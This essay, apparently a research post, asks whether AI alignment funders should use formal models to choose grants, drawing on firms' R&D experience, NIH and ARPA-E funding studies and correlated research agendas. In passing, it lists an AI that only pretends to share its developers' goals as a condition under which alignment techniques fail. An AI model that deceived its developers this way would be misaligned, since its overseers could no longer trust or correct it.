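Alignment funders have published almost no evidence on whether formal models improve their grants. Firms have faced similar choices for decades, so a skeptic could use their experience to argue against such models:

1. Firms had money at stake and decades to adopt optimization if it paid.
2. Very few did, and firms that rely mainly on financial figures rate their own portfolios as weaker.
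3. Firms struggled with formal methods because their forecasts were unreliable and they had several goals at once. Both problems are at least as serious in alignment research.
4. Alignment funders should therefore not let formal models decide which projects get money.

### Would firms have noticed if optimization paid?

Firms' failure to adopt optimization is strong evidence against it only if they could have seen the benefit. A manager who chooses projects with a model never learns what the rejected projects would have earned. Comparing firms would also take a long time, because profits from new products vary so much.

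Suppose two otherwise identical firms each launch ten products a year, and the profit from a product has a standard deviation as large as its average. One firm optimizes its portfolio, which raises its average profit by 20%. The expected gap between the firms would take about 20 years to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If optimization raised profits by only 5%, it would take about 320 years. The corporate record therefore makes enormous gains unlikely, since someone would probably have noticed them, but it is weak evidence against modest ones.

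A gain too small to notice can still be worth the trouble if the budget is large enough. Suppose a model costs $1 million a year to run and makes each dollar achieve 5% more. A firm that spends $10 million on R&D would lose by using it, but a funder that gives away $1 billion would gain the equivalent of $49 million. The 5% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be zero or negative.

Firms also rejected models for reasons unrelated to results, as Souder found in five organizations.

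The survey results are weaker evidence still, because they concern financial ranking and come from managers' ratings of their own portfolios. The skeptic's better argument here is that optimization uses the same forecasts as ranking, so bad forecasts that spoil a ranked list will also spoil an optimized portfolio. Optimization could even make the problem worse, because it searches harder for projects with high estimates and so finds more of the overestimated ones. But the surveys can't show that bad forecasts were to blame, since the firms that relied on financial figures may have been less careful.

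### Are alignment funders worse placed than firms?

Alignment funders do have worse information than firms. A firm eventually learns what a product earned, but a funder may never learn whether a project made advanced AI safer. A training method might work on today's models and fail on more capable ones. The funder therefore can't easily correct its estimates by comparing past forecasts with results.

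Experts also disagree about what research is worth. A comment on *my cost effectiveness unit*, a 2026 blog post about comparing donations, describes an experiment by the forecaster Nuño Sempere. Six people valued pieces of research by comparing them in pairs. Their preferences were inconsistent, and their valuations differed widely.

But poor information is a problem for human judgment too. A grantmaker who rejects a project without writing down any numbers still relies on some belief about its chance of success. The skeptic needs to show that, when information is poor, people judge worse with formal models than without them. Dawes found instead that simple formulas combined ratings better than experts did. That result may not carry over to alignment grants, since Dawes studied outcomes that researchers could observe, such as students' grades.

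Alignment funders have an advantage in dealing with conflicting goals because they often have a single budget and few decision-makers. At the plastics manufacturer, each vice president controlled a separate budget.

An alignment funder may also have a simpler goal, that at least one approach works in time. A second successful product usually adds to a firm's profits, but a second solution to the same safety problem may add much less for a funder. Overlap between projects therefore matters more to the funder, and ranking projects one at a time doesn't account for it. This is an argument for some kind of model, even a very simple one.

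### A choice among three research agendas

Suppose a funder can afford two of three research agendas, A, B and C, which all cost the same. A and B each have a 20% chance of success, and C has a 15% chance. A and B share an assumption, for example that people can check an AI's work more easily than the AI can produce it. C doesn't need this assumption, and its success is independent of theirs.

Ranking by chance of success selects A and B. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is only 20%. For A and C, it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.85 = 32%.

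The correlation between A and B is probably somewhere between zero and one. If it is ρ, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

P(at least one) = 0.36 − 0.16ρ

This falls below 32% once ρ passes 0.25. Few grantmakers could say whether a correlation is 0.2 or 0.3, but they may find it easier to judge how likely the assumption is to be true. Suppose that A and B can succeed only if the assumption is true, and that their outcomes are independent if it is. The table keeps each agenda's overall chance of success at 20% and varies the probability that the assumption is true.

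| Chance that the assumption is true | Correlation between A and B | At least one success, A and B | At least one success, A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 36% | 32% |
| 80% | 0.06 | 35% | 32% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 32% | 32% |
| 40% | 0.38 | 30% | 32% |
| 20% | 1 | 20% | 32% |

With these numbers, the funder only has to decide whether the assumption is more likely true or false. If it is more likely false, A and C are the better pair.

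The funder could also choose A and C by following a simple rule, such as funding only one agenda per assumption. In this example, the rule loses at most 4 percentage points when the assumption is sound and gains up to 12 when it is doubtful. A larger funder could instead limit the share of its budget that depends on any one assumption, which would work like a strategic bucket with a maximum instead of a minimum.

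Which pair is better depends on how much the funder values a second success. If it is worth as much as the first, A and B are the better pair whatever their correlation, because they produce 0.4 successes on average and A and C produce 0.35. Even if A and B always succeed or fail together, they are the better pair when a second success is worth more than about 71% of the first.

C may also be less independent than it looks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists three sources of correlated errors in alignment research: AI agents with similar training, human reviewers with the same biases, and shared assumptions and methods. If the same AI model does much of the work on A and C, one blind spot could damage both. A correlation of 0.2 between A and C would cut the chance that at least one succeeds from 32% to 29%. A and B would then be the better pair unless the correlation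 between them exceeded about 0.43.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to judge such overlaps for real techniques. They begin with the case for using several techniques at once. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and a disaster requires all of them to fail, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

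They then checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals. For each pair of techniques, the next table counts the conditions that might make both fail.

| Pair of techniques | Shared weaknesses, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger AI | 6 |
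| Training on human feedback, and training on AI feedback | 5 |
| Having AIs debate in front of a human judge, and altering an AI's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 1 |

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favor a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others. A funder who picks C over B is using the same reasoning.

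They call their analysis exploratory. A count of shared weaknesses is only a rough guide to correlation, because some conditions are much more likely than others. Their judgments also vary. For iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, they list no vulnerability to deception in their table but treat it as possible in their text.

Even so, this approach takes far less work than a full model. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than 200 grants for technical AI safety in 2025, worth $157 million. For 200 grants, mean-variance optimization would need 19,900 correlations, while checking each grant against a list of ten assumptions would take 2,000 yes-or-no judgments, many of them quick.

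Mean-variance optimization would also penalize the chance of an unusually large success, which is what many alignment funders are looking for.

### What public research funders have found

Public research agencies resemble alignment funders more closely than firms do, because much of the research they pay for never earns revenue. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists score grant applications. NIH converts the scores to percentiles, where lower is better.

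Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined 102,740 funded grants with percentiles of 20 or better. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations to the resulting papers. When a grant from the more-cited half was compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

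The data came from an earlier study of more than 130,000 grants, which had found that better scores consistently went with more publications and citations. Both findings can be true. In the reanalysis by Fang and colleagues, each one-point improvement in percentile score went with about 9.6 more citations, so grants at the 5th percentile averaged roughly 96 more citations than grants at the 15th, a large difference when the median grant had about 128. But citations vary so much from grant to grant that the score does little to predict any one result. A funder that makes thousands of grants can still benefit from a small predictive advantage, but one that makes 20 may never see that benefit.

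Part of the link between scores and citations may be artificial. Citations per paper rose over the period while NIH became more selective, so newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. But the earlier study still found that scores predicted citations when it compared grants from the same field and year.

Grants with worse scores can also lead to important results. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes a study that used scores to identify the bottom 40% of grants from 1980 to 2007. Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* (2025) reports that about half of 557 approved drugs had links to research from this group. A link doesn't prove that a drug needed the grant, but the finding is a reason not to treat low-ranked research as worthless.

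Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could simply identify the top 20% of applications, then let NIH choose among them by lottery or according to its priorities. An alignment funder could similarly use scores to remove weak proposals, then choose strong ones that rely on different assumptions.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy research for the US government, already gives its staff this kind of freedom. Outside experts score each proposal, but a program director recommends which ones to fund. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, found that 55% of 165 completed projects would not have been funded if the agency had followed the ranking by average score. If the directors had ignored the scores completely, the figure would have been about 69%. Among proposals with the same average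 score, directors tended to choose those that divided the experts, and particularly favored those with at least one enthusiastic supporter.

Low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and commercial progress, but the sample was too small to rule out sizable differences. Their chance of producing a publication was 5.5 percentage points lower, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points lower to 9 points higher. Goldstein and Kearney also couldn't observe what the rejected high-scoring projects would have achieved, so the study can't show whether the directors chose better projects than the ranking would have.

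The directors' reasons are more useful to an alignment funder. ARPA-E encouraged the directors to spread money across different technologies, so that at least one was more likely to meet a program's target. For example, a program to develop better batteries for electric cars funded new electrode materials, new manufacturing methods and designs that did not use lithium. The outside experts typically read only about six proposals each, so they couldn't judge the balance of a whole program.

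NIH has moved in the same direction. About half of its institutes had used cut-off scores, called paylines, to decide which applications to fund, according to *Washington Update*, published by FASEB, a federation of biology societies. NIH has banned this since January 2026. Its *Leveraging Funding Policies Framework* says that a payline relies only on the overall score and may ignore other useful information from reviewers. But The Research Policy Dispatch, a newsletter, describes the change as part of a wider expansion of central control over federal grants, so NIH's decision is not evidence that discretion leads to better science.

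### Arguments over numbers in AI safety

Some people who advise AI safety donors want more explicit calculation. For example, *my cost effectiveness unit* proposes comparing every donation on one scale, where one unit means improving the expected value of the future by 1% for every $5 billion spent. In an illustration that uses partly invented numbers, AI safety nonprofits spend $1 billion a year and improve the future by 2%. Raising their budgets by 1%, or $10 million, makes them 0.1% more effective, so the extra money improves the future by 0.002%, which is exactly one unit.

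The same writer concedes that most people are bad at choosing such numbers, and that their errors would affect the results more than real differences between projects would. The post includes a formula for how large this problem can be. Suppose each estimate multiplies four independent factors, and each factor has a 50% chance of being within a given multiple of its best guess. The table shows how much better one project must look than another for there to be a 75% chance that it really is better.

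| Typical error in each factor | All four factors differ between the projects | Only one factor differs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.1 times as good | 1.4 times as good |
| 2 times | 7 times as good | 2.7 times as good |
| 3 times | 22 times as good | 4.7 times as good |

When two projects share a factor, an error in it affects both equally and cancels out. Two ways of testing AI models for deception, for example, might share an estimate of how much detecting deception matters. Grantmakers can compare those two far more reliably than they can compare either one with a campaign for new laws.

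A Longview Philanthropy staff member said in a 2025 discussion, *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, that Longview already uses cost-effectiveness estimates. The discussion was about whether anyone evaluates AI safety charities the way GiveWell evaluates global health charities.

Another approach is to forecast events that people can later check. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* considered 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money in July 2026, each with no donation, a partial donation and full funding. For Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI models, the outcome was whether a leading AI company or a government institute would document its use of those tools in an official evaluation. Comparing the forecasts with and without funding gives an estimate of what a donation would change.

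Forecasts like these could eventually give alignment funders the track record they lack. But the exercise left out proposals, such as community resources and public-awareness projects, that didn't suit its chosen kind of outcome. A funder that relied on such forecasts might neglect useful work because nobody could define a clear result for it.

Others doubt that funders can gain most by choosing among proposals. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman (2026) considers a grantmaker who finds or creates a project ten times as good as the minimum standard, and moves $1 million to it from a project that only just meets the standard. This gains the equivalent of $9 million, while correctly funding a $1 million project that is one and a half times as good as the minimum gains only $500,000. One such find is therefore worth 18 good decisions about borderline projects.

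Coefficient Giving is moving in this direction. It has long tried to equalize marginal returns, so that another dollar would do about as much good in any of its funds. Constrained optimization with partial funding does the same, although Coefficient relies largely on judgment. Now that its budget is growing, it wants to focus less on such trade-offs and more on ambitious new projects.

This is a good argument against spending all of a grantmaker's time on models, but a weaker one against using them at all, because someone still has to recognize that a new project is ten times as good as the minimum. A model that speeds up routine decisions could also free staff to look for such projects.

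### Four ways to use a model

A funder can use a model without giving it the final decision. The table compares four uses.

| Use | What the model controls | What firms' experience shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how to divide the whole budget | Every grant | Few firms have tried it, so there is little evidence on results |
| Ranking projects within reserved shares | The order of similar projects | Firms that use strategic methods rate their portfolios higher, but nobody has separated the effect of the ranking |
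| Checking a portfolio that people chose | Nothing, but it can prompt changes | A chart led one firm to halve its project list, but experiments show that displays can mislead |
| Finding the source of a disagreement | Nothing | Users of scorecards value the discussion, but nobody has shown that it improves their choices |

The corporate record is most relevant to using a formal model to make funding decisions. Firms have found this difficult to introduce, particularly where people can't follow the calculation, as at BMW, but their record doesn't show that the resulting portfolios are worse. The S-process shows that software can divide a funder's whole budget if people supply the estimates, though nobody has tested whether its grants achieve more than grants chosen without it.

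Ranking within reserved shares has a firmer basis, since estimates are more reliable when projects are similar. The record is also more relevant here because firms have used financial ranking widely. Their experience gives funders reason to put little weight on small differences in rank and to watch for applicants who relabel their projects to compete in an easier category.

Using a formal model only to check grants that people have already chosen requires even less precision. Suppose a funder has chosen $100 million of grants, then finds that $70 million depends on the assumption that people can evaluate an AI's work more easily than the AI can produce it. If its staff think the assumption is probably false, they can look for alternatives among the proposals they rejected, and if they think it is probably true, they may leave the portfolio alone.

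Models can also help people work out why they disagree. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) analyzes whether an AI company should take extra computing power for safety research from customers or from research that makes its models more capable. If much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power, slowing capability research gives that progress more time, while extra computing power for safety adds relatively little. Two people who disagree about the source can check whether it is because they disagree about how much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power.

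The three agendas offer a similar opportunity. Suppose one grantmaker thinks the assumption behind A and B has an 80% chance of being true, and another thinks 30%. Instead of arguing for weeks about which pair to fund, they could look for a way to test the assumption first. If its true chance is 50%, either pair has a 32% chance of at least one success. With an early test that settled the matter, the funder could choose A and B if the assumption held, with a 64% chance of at least one success, and C if it failed, with a 15% chance. The overall chance would rise to 39.5%, so a cheap test could be worth more than a better estimate of the correlation.
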